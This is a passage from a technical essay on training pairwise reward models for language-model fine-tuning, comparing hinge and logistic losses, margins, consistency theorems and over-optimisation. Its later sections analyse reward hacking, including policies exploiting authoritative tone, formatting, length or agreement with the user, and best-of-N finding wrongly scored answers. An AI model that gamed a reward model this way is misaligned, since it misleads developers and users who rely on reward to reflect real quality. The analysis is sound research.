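For a linear head on fixed features, the hinge and logistic losses are more closely related than their formulas suggest. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. They assumed that the data are separable, meaning that some weight vector orders every training pair correctly. The logistic loss then has no finite minimum point, because doubling such a weight vector doubles every score gap and reduces the loss further. Soudry and colleagues proved that after t steps the weights are

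w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the ranking SVM's hard-margin solution. The remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t, if it grows at all. The weights keep getting larger, but their direction approaches that of ŵ, and the direction alone determines the ranking.

This happens because, under the logistic loss, the influence of a correctly ordered pair shrinks roughly as exp(−score gap). A pair with a gap of 10 has about 22,000 times the influence of one with a gap of 20. Eventually the pairs with the smallest gaps determine almost every training step. These are the same pairs whose constraints bind in the ranking SVM, where the hinge loss drops the others entirely.

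The three-page example from the previous section had hard-margin weights of (0.6, 0.2), which gave scores of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose we instead minimise the total logistic loss by gradient descent, starting from zero with a step size of 0.2. The weights have the right direction from the first step because the example happens to be symmetrical. The scores are about 14, 7 and 0 after 1,000 steps, and about 28, 14 and 0 after a million.

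None of this affects a search engine, which only sorts the pages. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 7 means that about one person in a thousand would disagree with the order, and a gap of 14 means about one in a million. The reward model's predictions have become far more confident without any new comparisons. In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, doubling every score also has the same effect as halving the KL penalty's weight β.

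The theorem requires separable data, fixed features, plain gradient descent with a small enough constant step, and no lasting penalty on the weights. The slope of the loss must also fade exponentially. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to many other losses and to linear networks of any depth, but showed that the result fails when the slope fades too slowly.

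The hinge loss on its own does not meet these conditions. Without the penalty on large weights, gradient descent stops once every gap reaches 1, and the direction of the weights at that point can depend on where they started. The ranking SVM therefore gets its wide margin from the penalty, whereas with the logistic loss, gradient descent itself tends towards one. A reward model trained with a bare hinge loss instead of the logistic loss could lose this tendency.

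Even when all the conditions hold, the direction converges very slowly. The remaining error typically shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so going from 1,000 steps to a million only halves it. Developers usually train a reward model for a single pass through the comparisons to avoid overfitting, so they stop long before the direction converges.

Fine-tuning a whole language model breaks the conditions more seriously. The hidden representations change during training, so there is no fixed set of difference vectors with a widest margin to find. Developers also commonly use adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which Soudry and colleagues say lead to a different solution. Human comparisons are noisy too. In the summarisation project, even the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so a linear head on frozen features probably could not order every pair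 correctly.

Razin and colleagues applied the theorem to reward models by assuming frozen representations and separable data. Without the first assumption, their equations have extra terms that depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. However, they trained the whole model in their experiment with agreeing and disagreeing answers, and the widest-margin direction correctly ordered all the reworded pairs for models already tuned to follow instructions and about 97% of them for the other models. The theorem may be a reasonable guide in simple cases, but we cannot learn much about large, noisy datasets from an experiment with eight handwritten answers.

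### Margins based on the strength of a preference

Some developers have put an explicit margin back into the logistic loss. When Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2, its 2023 language model, it used labellers' ratings of how much better the preferred answer was. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give the formula as

loss = log(1 + exp(m − score gap)),

where one version set m to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". At a score gap of 1, the loss is 2.13 for a significantly better answer and 0.31 for a negligibly better one, so training pushes harder to widen the first gap.

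Unlike the ranking SVM's loss, Llama 2's keeps falling after the gap has passed the margin m. Under the conditions of Soudry and colleagues' theorem, m would not affect the final ranking, because for large gaps it only multiplies a comparison's influence by a constant (about 20 when m = 3), while that influence shrinks exponentially as the gap grows.

In a hard-margin ranking SVM, by contrast, changing the required leads can change the ranking. If the first page in the three-page example must beat the second by 3 and the second must beat the third by 1, the weights become (1.4, −0.2) instead of (0.6, 0.2), so the second feature now counts against a page. Llama 2's margin can still make a difference in practice, because training stops early and comparisons conflict.

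According to Lambert, Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. Meta still collected the ratings. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta treated the top two of four preference strengths as equivalent and discarded the comparisons with weaker preferences.

For HelpSteer2, a 2024 preference dataset, researchers instead used the ratings to weight the loss, multiplying it by 3, 2 or 1 depending on the strength of the preference. Another approach turns each rating into a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest. The loss on a comparison is then lowest at a particular gap between the two scores, 2.9 for the strongest preference and 0.6 for the weakest, and rises if the gap widens further.

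Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose all these numbers by hand, without any model of how people assign the ratings. Their method learns thresholds that divide the range of score gaps into levels of preference, much as Herbrich and colleagues divided a range of scores into grades. On new data, it predicted the strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time. But its scores too can keep growing if the model fits all the training data and nothing penalises large scores.

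Liu and colleagues treat each rating as an estimate of how many people would prefer the answer. In their experiments, finer ratings produced more accurate reward models, and including some ties also helped. Their theory covers both the hinge loss and the logistic loss, so a reward model could return to the hinge loss and still use the information in finer ratings and ties.

### Where developers use pairwise reward models now

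The plain Bradley–Terry loss remains the default. Lambert describes the most common kind of reward model as a linear head trained with this loss, and says that no popular modification has become the single best practice.

Recent progress has come from data at least as much as from new losses. *Human-AI Curation Synergy* describes the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers assembled 40 million comparisons. People verified some of the labels, and language models used these to guide their curation of the rest. The researchers then trained simple Bradley–Terry models on 26 million of the comparisons, about 400 times as many as in Stiennon and colleagues' dataset. These models achieved the best results on seven major reward-model benchmarks. When the researchers varied the data, they found that careful curation mattered as well as quantity. This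 suggests that the standard loss had not been the main obstacle to better benchmark scores, though it leaves open how the models behave under heavy optimisation.

The main alternative for open-ended answers is a generative reward model, a language model that reads the answers and writes a judgment. Many developers now use these judges instead of reward models to produce preference data. The Skywork models outperformed the latest generative reward models on the benchmarks, and Lambert also finds that generative models tend to do worse on such tests. Even when a judge replaces the labellers, its verdicts can still be used as comparisons to train a pairwise reward model.

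Comparisons are less necessary when an answer is either right or wrong. If a program can check the solution to a mathematics problem or run tests on code, the result can be the reward, with no learned score. Developers can also use correctness labels to train an outcome reward model, which estimates the chance that an answer is correct and does not need two answers to the same prompt. Or they can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one and train an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, with the check replacing the labeller.

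## What does minimising the hinge loss guarantee, and what does it lose?

A low total hinge loss guarantees few misordered pairs, but the total can only be low if people mostly agree. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B. The average hinge loss on this pair is then at least 0.8, which guarantees only that the ranking goes against the preferences of at most 80% of the labellers. Either order meets that guarantee, since ranking A first goes against 40% of them and ranking B first against 60%.

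A surrogate loss is consistent if the score that minimises it with unlimited data also minimises the expected number of misordered pairs. If a loss is inconsistent, collecting more comparisons will not fix the problem.

### One pair: the hinge keeps the direction and loses the strength

Let p be the share of labellers who prefer A, with p above one half, and let g be A's lead over B. For g between −1 and 1, the average hinge loss is

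p(1 − g) + (1 − p)(1 + g) = 1 − (2p − 1)g.

This falls as g grows, so the best gap is at least 1. Beyond 1, the majority's comparisons add nothing to the loss, while the minority's add more and more. The best gap is therefore exactly 1, whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. (If everyone agrees, any gap of 1 or more will do.)

The average logistic loss is lowest where the Bradley–Terry model predicts the true share, σ(g) = p, which gives

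g = log(p / (1 − p)).

| Share preferring A | Best gap, hinge | Best gap, logistic | Policy's odds of A, hinge | Policy's odds of A, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.41 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 2.94 | 2.7 | 19 |

Both losses rank A first, so best-of-N picks A with either. But KL-regularised training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(gap/β). The last two columns show the result when β = 1 and the reference policy finds A and B equally likely. With the logistic fit, the policy's odds match the labellers'. With the hinge fit, the policy favours A equally strongly in both cases, which is too much for a 60% majority and far too little for a 95% majority.

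Adjusting β does not solve this, because matching the labellers' odds with the hinge score would take a β of about 2.5 for the first pair and 0.34 for the second, and a training run normally uses a single β for all prompts. The policy therefore moves as far from its starting point for a near tie as for a preference that almost everyone shares.

### Three answers: a tie that more data cannot break

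With three answers, the hinge loss can lose part of the order too. Suppose labellers compare answers a, b and c equally often, and their preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly:

- 60% prefer a to b
- 55% prefer b to c
- about 64.7% prefer a to c.

For each pair taken alone, a score gap of 1 minimises the average hinge loss. But gaps add up along the order, so if a scores 1 above b and b scores 1 above c, then a scores 2 above c. Each labeller who prefers c to a then adds a loss of 3 instead of 2. The table shows the sum of the three pairs' average losses for some possible scores.

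| Lead of a over b | Lead of b over c | Total hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.51 |

The last row is the unique optimum. As long as a leads c by less than 1, widening a's lead over b lowers the total loss by 0.49 per unit, while widening b's lead over c lowers it by only 0.39. The whole lead of 1 therefore goes between a and b, leaving b level with c. Moving c further down would lower the loss on comparisons of b and c by 0.10 per unit but raise it on comparisons of a and c by 0.35. So b and c stay tied, even though a clear majority prefers b.

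This tie needs neither an even split nor a penalty on large weights, unlike the earlier tie between two contradictory users of the ranking SVM.

The logistic loss recovers the order, with gaps of 0.41 between a and b and 0.20 between b and c. Their sum, 0.61, is also the best gap between a and c, so the logistic loss, unlike the hinge loss, can reach its minimum on all three pairs at once.

We can also use both sets of scores in KL-regularised training. We set β = 1, give the three answers equal probability under the reference policy, and treat the Bradley–Terry scores (0.61, 0.20 and 0) as the true rewards.

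| Policy | Probabilities of a, b, c | Average true reward | KL divergence | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.269 |
| Trained on hinge score | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.392 | 0.123 | 0.268 |
| Trained on logistic score | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.334 | 0.033 | 0.301 |

The hinge score leads to better answers on average, but only by moving the policy much further from the reference policy. The resulting policy is no better than the reference policy by the measure that training is meant to maximise. A developer could correct some of this with a larger β, but no value of β would make the policy favour b over c.

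### Rounding off the corner

Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, proved that the pairwise hinge loss is inconsistent in a closely related setting. Each item is either positive or negative, for example relevant or irrelevant, and AUC is the chance that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one. If two items are positive with probabilities η and η′, the odds that the first is the positive one, given that exactly one of them is, are

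η(1 − η′) / [η′(1 − η)].

These are the odds of a Bradley–Terry model with hidden scores log(η/(1 − η)), so the setting is a special case of Bradley–Terry in which some pairs occur more often than others.

Gao and Zhou's counterexample also has three items. Probabilities of 50%, 55% and 65% satisfy its conditions, and the hinge optimum ties the first two items and puts the third ahead by 1. The hinge loss is calibrated, meaning that minimising it on any single pair puts the two items in the right order. Gao and Zhou showed that calibration is necessary for consistency but not sufficient, because the same set of scores has to order all the pairs.

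They also found that a pairwise loss is consistent with AUC if it is convex, has no corners, never increases as the gap grows, and slopes downwards at a gap of zero. The logistic and exponential losses qualify. The hinge loss meets every condition except one, because it has a corner at a gap of 1. At the scores that minimise the loss, the pressures to raise and lower each item's score must balance. With a smooth loss, they cannot balance for both of two tied items if one is more likely to be positive. At a corner, the slope jumps, so the pressures can balance for both items despite this difference.

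The first of two easy repairs is to raise the hinge loss to a power above 1, for instance by squaring it. In the example with a, b and c, the squared hinge gives gaps of about 0.20 and 0.10, so it recovers the order. It also keeps some information about how strong the majority is, because the gap that minimises it for a single pair is 2p − 1, which is 0.2 for a 60% majority and 0.9 for a 95% majority.

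The second repair replaces the corner with a smooth curve that extends a distance ε on either side. This is consistent for any positive ε, but in the same example b leads c by only about 0.88ε, or 0.09 when ε is 0.1. A small error in training could easily reverse that lead.

Gao and Zhou's bounds also show that the plain hinge loss is safe when every item is certainly positive or certainly negative. In that case, training that brings the loss to within 0.01 of its minimum guarantees an AUC within about 0.014 of the best possible for the logistic loss and 0.01 for the hinge. In general, the same training guarantees an AUC only within 0.2 of the best possible for the logistic loss. Training a reward model to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones comes close to the certain case, provided the program that checks the solutions is reliable.

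### When preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry

The logistic loss succeeds with a, b and c because their preferences are assumed to follow a Bradley–Terry model. In *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013) instead allowed almost any form of preferences and any score for each item. Finding the scores that minimise the expected number of misordered pairs is then NP-hard. Since computers can minimise most convex losses efficiently, no such loss can be consistent for every population unless P = NP. The difficulty here comes from cycles in majority preferences, whereas Höffgen and colleagues' hardness result came from the limits of a linear score.

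Duchi and colleagues proved that the usual convex pairwise losses are inconsistent even in the low-noise setting, where the best order is easy to find. In this setting, the net majority for a over c must be at least the sum of the net majorities for a over b and b over c. Adding margins that depend on preference strength does not restore consistency.

This does not contradict the good results for the logistic loss under Bradley–Terry. In the three-answer example, the net majorities are 20 points for a over b, 10 for b over c and 29.4 for a over c. The low-noise condition requires the last to be at least 30. A Bradley–Terry population whose pairs are all compared equally often always fails this condition, because a net majority grows more slowly as it approaches 100 points.

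It is easy to find a population for which the logistic loss fails. Suppose 51% prefer a to b, 95% prefer b to c and 60% prefer a to c. The order that misorders the fewest pairs is a, b, c. When all pairs are compared equally often, though, the logistic loss ranks answers by their total share of wins, which is 1.11 for a and 1.44 for b. It puts b ahead of a by about 0.5, against the majority. The hinge loss produces a tie between a and b, so on this pair it is less wrong than the logistic loss. (One might still choose b as the better compromise, since it does so well against c, but that is a different goal from minimising misordered pairs.)

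Duchi and colleagues address this by pooling the votes on each pair before training. The loss then includes only the direction that the majority prefers, weighted by the net majority. In the original example, this leaves a over b with weight 0.20, b over c with 0.10 and a over c with 0.29. Because the minority votes have cancelled out, a wide gap no longer adds to the loss, and the hinge loss is zero for any scores that rank a, b and c in that order with gaps of at least 1. This method is consistent whenever the majority preferences contain no cycles, even with a plain hinge loss.

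However, the scores no longer reflect how large each majority was. The logistic loss would lose this information too, since its gaps would grow without limit once no dissenting votes remained. Pooling also needs several judgments of the same pair. Reward-model datasets seldom have them because a typical answer appears in only one comparison (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*), so the net majority is usually one person's choice.

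### A theorem that seems to clear the hinge loss

A more recent paper, *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), appears to show that the hinge loss preserves order after all. It states that minimising any calibrated loss with unlimited data yields a reward that ranks all answers in the true order. The theorem mainly assumes that a majority prefers one answer to another exactly when the first has the higher true reward, and that every pair has some chance of being compared.

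The example with a, b and c meets both assumptions, since each majority agrees with the true rewards and labellers compare all three pairs. The hinge loss is calibrated, but minimising it gives b and c equal scores, so the theorem cannot hold as stated.

The proof goes wrong where it borrows a result about ordinary classifiers, which assumes that a classifier can assign any number to each pair. In a reward model, that number must be the difference between two scores. An unrestricted classifier could give all three pairs a gap of 1, for a total hinge loss of 2.41, whereas the lowest total a reward model can reach is 2.51. Gao and Zhou had identified the same obstacle. The theorem also fails for the logistic loss if preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry, as the example with the 51% majority shows.

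The conclusion holds for two of the losses that the paper was written to support. The ramp loss falls from 1 at a gap of −1 to 0 at a gap of 1 and is flat on either side, and the sigmoid loss is a smooth version of it. Both are symmetric, meaning that the losses at gaps of g and −g always add up to the same number. With the ramp loss, a labeller who disagrees with the order adds a loss of 1, however wide the gap. Leads of 1, 1 and 2 are therefore all optimal, and the order survives. However, these losses are not convex, so training can get stuck at a poor solution. Like the hinge loss, they also don't recover how strong a preference is.

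Nishimori and colleagues compared the losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the true reward was the digit itself and Bradley–Terry probabilities determined the labels. They trained small networks on 10,000 pairs and measured how often the networks scored the larger digit higher on new pairs. In some runs they also flipped a share of the labels at random.

| Loss | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
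|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Hinge | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |

Results with the hinge and logistic losses never differed by more than a percentage point, even though only the logistic loss is consistent for the unflipped data. With this many pairs and 100 passes through them, errors from limited data and overfitting probably mattered much more than consistency, which describes behaviour with unlimited data. The ramp loss did better at every noise level, and its advantage grew with the share of wrong labels.

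### When the model cannot separate similar answers

The results so far assume that each answer can be given any score, but a real reward model uses a network that can represent only some scoring functions. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked whether a model with close to the lowest surrogate loss in its class also misorders close to the fewest pairs. They proved that neither the hinge nor the logistic loss gives any useful guarantee of this kind if the class meets three conditions: it includes a model that gives every answer the same score; for any given pair, some model in the class orders it correctly; and for some pairs of very similar answers, no model in the class can give the two answers more than slightly different scores.

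One pair is enough for the proof. Suppose everyone prefers one of two nearly identical answers, but no model in the class can score them more than 0.01 apart. A model that gives every answer the same score has a hinge loss of 1, while the best possible loss is 0.99. For the logistic loss, the figures are 0.693 and 0.688. The constant score is therefore within 0.01 of the best loss, but its error rate is 100% because a tie counts as an error. As the answers become more alike, the difference in loss shrinks towards zero while the error rate stays the same.

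The paper's abstract says that minimising the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high, which is a stronger claim than the theorem. In the proof, only the gap between the surrogate loss and its best achievable value goes to zero, and the hinge loss itself stays near 1. If the average hinge loss were close to zero, very few pairs could be misordered.

The theorem also requires a limit on the size of the scores. If a model could multiply its scores by 1,000, a gap of 0.01 would become a gap of 10. Elsewhere in the paper, Mohri and Zhong assume that language models can scale their outputs in this way. They use this to prove that driving the logistic loss to zero on a finite set of comparisons without contradictions removes every ranking error. The negative result therefore applies best to models whose scores stay small because of a weight penalty or a short training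 run.

Their remedy is to subtract a margin γ from the score gap, as Llama 2's loss did. For the hinge loss, this just raises the required lead from 1 to 1 + γ. They then compare losses when the required margin is out of reach. Suppose the largest gap a model can produce is 1 and γ is 2. Even if the model orders every pair correctly with a gap of 1, their bound guarantees only that it misorders at most 67% of pairs with the hinge loss, 62% with the logistic loss and 30% with the cube of the hinge loss. They conclude that cubing the hinge improves the guarantee, but this comparison depends on setting a margin the model cannot reach. With γ = 0, the same bound for the plain hinge loss would guarantee no errors, since every gap meets the required lead of 1.

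In Mohri and Zhong's experiment on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, with γ = 1, final ranking accuracy was 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for a squared loss and 99.7% for the cubed hinge. Human labels are too inconsistent for anyone to predict 99.7% of new ones, so these figures probably measure fit to the training data. They did not test the plain hinge loss.

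They got more convincing results by adding to the logistic loss a margin that grows with the difference in meaning between two answers. On the most ambiguous fifth of test comparisons from another dataset, UltraFeedback, accuracy was 59% without a margin, 65% for a method with a fixed margin and 70% with the adaptive one. Requiring the same margin for every pair, as the ranking SVM does, may therefore be a poor choice when many answers mean nearly the same thing.

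### Is the order all one needs?

A defender of the hinge loss can reply that the strengths it discards were never reliable. Sun and colleagues set out the assumptions needed to derive the Bradley–Terry model from human labels: each answer has a fixed true value, each labeller perceives this value with some personal bias, and the difference between the biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution. Assuming a normal distribution instead gives a different model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The actual differences may follow neither distribution.

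Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model give similar relative strengths. The gap for a 95% majority is 7.3 times the gap for a 60% majority under Bradley–Terry, and 6.5 times under Thurstone's model. The hinge loss makes the two gaps equal, so it gives no estimate of relative strength. Bradley–Terry's estimate is likely to be better than none, even if the model is somewhat wrong.

A more serious objection is that agreement among labellers doesn't measure importance. Nearly everyone might prefer an answer without a typing error to the same answer with one, but only slightly. The logistic loss gives such a pair a large reward gap because labellers agree, and KL-regularised training then shifts the policy strongly over a trivial difference. The hinge loss avoids this by treating all majorities alike, but it also gives no extra weight to large majorities on things that matter.

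Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model does not need accurate strengths at all. Its purpose is to identify good answers, so any score that puts them in the right order should be enough. They call this property order consistency and show that the Bradley–Terry model has it. They also propose an alternative objective that developers can train with off-the-shelf binary classifiers. To compare the two approaches, they ran more than 12,000 experiments, covering every combination of

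- 6 language models
- 2 datasets
- 3 ways of sampling answers
- 6 levels of label noise
- 3 reward-model implementations
- 4 amounts of labelled data
- 5 random seeds.

They report that classification works well as an alternative to Bradley–Terry. This is evidence that a reward model can do without the Bradley–Terry loss, but not that the pairwise hinge loss is an adequate replacement.

The argument is sound for best-of-N. For KL-regularised training, Nishimori and colleagues proved a weaker result. If a score ranks all answers in the true order, the policy that is optimal for that score has a higher average true reward than the reference policy. However, that policy may move further from the reference in KL divergence than the improvement requires, as the policy trained on the hinge score did.

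Minimising the hinge loss can also produce the wrong order, as it did with a, b and c. This matters less when each prompt has only two answers, as in Anthropic's dataset. There is then only one gap per prompt, and the hinge loss gets the majority's direction right if the model can fit each prompt separately. With several answers per prompt, as in the rankings OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, the gaps can conflict again. Squaring the hinge loss removes this conflict when preferences follow Bradley–Terry, but only for pairs that labellers might compare.

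## Why can a model that orders almost every pair correctly fail once it is optimised?

A reward model's loss and accuracy are both averages over the pairs in a dataset, whereas optimisation depends on which answers get the very highest scores. A model that orders nearly all new comparisons correctly can still be wrong about those answers. Such a mistake may affect very few pairs in the data and still decide what the policy does.

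### One bad answer in a thousand

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally likely answers. The quality of 999 of them is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward model orders these perfectly. The remaining answer has a quality of 0, but the model scores it highest. The model misorders only the 999 pairs that include this answer, out of 499,500 pairs in total, so it gets 99.8% of pairs right.

Best-of-N gives a good result as long as the worthless answer is not among the N draws. Each draw misses it with probability 0.999, and the best of N ordinary answers has an average quality of about N/(N + 1). If the same answer can come up more than once,

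expected quality ≈ 0.999^N × N/(N + 1).

| N | Chance of returning the worthless answer | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

Quality peaks near N = 31. Beyond about N = 690, the result is worse on average than a single random answer, although the average score is still rising.

The mistake would barely show in the training loss. If the worthless answer outscores the others by 1 on average, its pairs have an average hinge loss of 2. But these pairs make up only 0.2% of the data, so they add 0.004 to the average training loss.

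The argument does not involve a loss function. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so scores that give the same order give the same results, whether they come from the hinge loss, the logistic loss or a hand-written formula.

In KL-regularised training, the size of the scoring error matters too. Suppose the ordinary answers' scores equal their quality and β is 0.1. If the worthless answer scores 1.1, the optimal policy produces it 2.6% of the time and the average quality is still 0.88. If it scores 2, the policy produces it more than 99% of the time. Stronger optimisation has a similar effect. With a score of 1.1, lowering β to 0.02 raises the worthless answer's share to 88%. The choice of loss can affect how much a wrongly scored answer outscores the others, so it might matter here even though it makes no difference to the argument about best-of-N.

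Accuracy tests have the same weakness as the training loss. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out that ranking accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't account for how often the policy would produce those answers. They prove that the only kind of evaluation that respects both people's preferences and the frequency of each answer is a form of win rate, which measures how often the policy's answers beat another model's.

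A reward model's accuracy loosely predicts how well a policy optimised against it will perform. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two. In the experiments of *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), the most accurate reward model was not necessarily the most effective. Accuracy still mattered there. One inaccurate model produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but the gold reward did not rise with it.

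### Where wrong scores come from

The worthless answer might have ranked first because a tired labeller picked it by accident, because the training data contained nothing like it, or because labellers liked its confident tone. Each is an example of a different source of error.

The most familiar cause is noise. Labellers disagree and make slips, and a model trained on limited data picks up some of these errors. Selecting the highest-scoring answers then favours those whose errors raised their scores. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, error accounts on average for half of the top answer's lead over the average score.

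Noise of this kind only slows improvement, but wrong labels can reverse it. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues with 25% label noise, about the rate at which human labellers disagree. Best-of-N got worse once N exceeded 16, probably because the wrong labels had led to errors that were unusually large or concentrated on poor answers.

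A reward model can also score answers wrongly when they are unlike its training data. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how strong optimisation moves a policy towards answers that were rare in those data, where the score is less reliable. Many scoring functions can fit the same comparisons but score other answers differently. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give an example from image recognition. A model that recognises insects in natural photographs may fail when the background is unusual, because it has learned to associate foliage with insects.

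Finally, labellers may favour the wrong features. Wang and colleagues note that policies can exploit an authoritative tone or neat formatting if these reliably won labellers' approval. The same is true of length and agreement with the user. In such cases the reward model may predict the labellers' choices perfectly. Maier and colleagues distinguish this misspecification from errors that arise when a model cannot represent the best function, has limited data or stops training too soon. Misspecification would remain even without those errors.

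A better surrogate loss could help most with noisy labels. In Nishimori and colleagues' experiment, the ramp loss performed much better than the logistic loss when labels were wrong. Unfamiliar answers are a harder problem, because the comparisons contain no direct evidence about them. A different loss may change how the model extrapolates, but developers cannot tell from the existing data whether the change is an improvement. If the labels favour the wrong feature, a better surrogate does not help at all, because even a consistent loss with unlimited data would reproduce the labellers' mistake.

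### A small average error is not enough

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri and colleagues address the general problem that a reward model can fit its training data closely and still lead to a policy with high regret. Regret is how far a policy's true reward falls short of a better policy's. The thousand-answer example shows how this can happen. Whatever average error one tolerates, a bad answer can be rare enough to stay within it, and enough optimisation will still find that answer.

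Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how fast this can happen with best-of-N. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and some maximum R. They measure the reward model's error, ε², as the average squared difference between the learned and true rewards, over answers drawn from the reference policy. Once N is large enough, the regret is at most about

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²),

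ignoring constant factors. Here C measures coverage. It is the ratio of an answer's probability under the better policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the better policy's answers. A low C means that the reference policy already produces good answers fairly often.

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows, because N draws can be up to N times as likely as a single draw to include a particular wrongly scored answer. In the thousand-answer example, if the worthless answer scores 1 and the other scores equal the true quality, ε² is 0.001. The second term then reaches 1, the entire range of quality, at N = 1,000.

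This is a worst-case bound, and the regret in the example is below it, with a 63% chance of returning the worthless answer at N = 1,000. But Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which the regret grows at roughly the rate of the second term, because of answers that are improbable under the reference policy. For any method of choosing among sampled answers, there are cases in which the regret is at least a quarter of √(C · ε²).

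*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) finds a similar split for KL-regularised training. Its bound on regret depends on the score's error on the labelled answers and on how well those answers cover the ones the policy comes to favour. If rewards are bounded, the error is too, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large.

### Almost every learned reward is hackable

A developer might want a stronger guarantee, that raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if this holds for every change from one policy to another. They proved that, when policies can act at random, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions. It also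 holds when only near-optimal policies are considered, because that set still includes every small variation of some policy.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms. (For any finite set of policies that differ in their behaviour, some non-trivial unhackable proxy exists.) If the robot can also act at random, the same proxy becomes hackable. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. One that cleans just the bedroom half the time, and does nothing otherwise, earns an average of 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

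Even a reward model that orders every answer correctly can be hackable. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and learned scores of 1, 0.1 and 0. Switching from a policy that always gives the middle answer to one that gives the best and worst answers equally often raises the average score from 0.1 to 0.5, but lowers the average true reward from 0.9 to 0.5. To rule this out, the gaps between scores must have the right relative sizes as well as the right signs.

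However, neither best-of-N nor KL-regularised training would make that change, because both shift probability towards better answers when the order is correct. The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that an optimiser would find it, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not be hacked. They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards "are almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the claim about hackability much better than the claim about safe optimisation.

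### How large errors affect the outcome

Whether optimisation keeps improving quality depends on how common very large errors are and which answers they affect. A simple way to study this is to write the score as quality plus error, keep only the answers that score above a threshold, and raise the threshold.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse the case where quality and error are jointly normal. For a high threshold m,

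average quality ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of quality, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. They assume that a is larger than b, but the fraction is positive whenever the score is positively correlated with quality to begin with. In this model, a score that starts out useful therefore stays useful, even if the errors depend on quality. Over-optimisation requires some departure from it.

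One possible departure is a limit on quality. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) consider quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, with independent errors that follow an exponential distribution. If the average error is 0.1, selection raises average quality to 0.90, and raising the threshold further has no effect.

Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if such errors are independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of answers scoring above a threshold returns to the average for all answers as the threshold rises. This happens because nearly all extreme scores come from huge errors, which are unrelated to the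 quality of the answers.

A high correlation between score and quality offers less protection against over-optimisation than one might expect. As a rough guide for errors with thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting a fraction of at least √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.99, the smallest fraction is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the thousand-answer example, with the worthless answer scoring 1.1, the correlation is 0.993 and the guide gives 12%. The best N in that example selects roughly the top 3%, so the guide is stricter than necessary in this case.

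#### When a KL penalty fails

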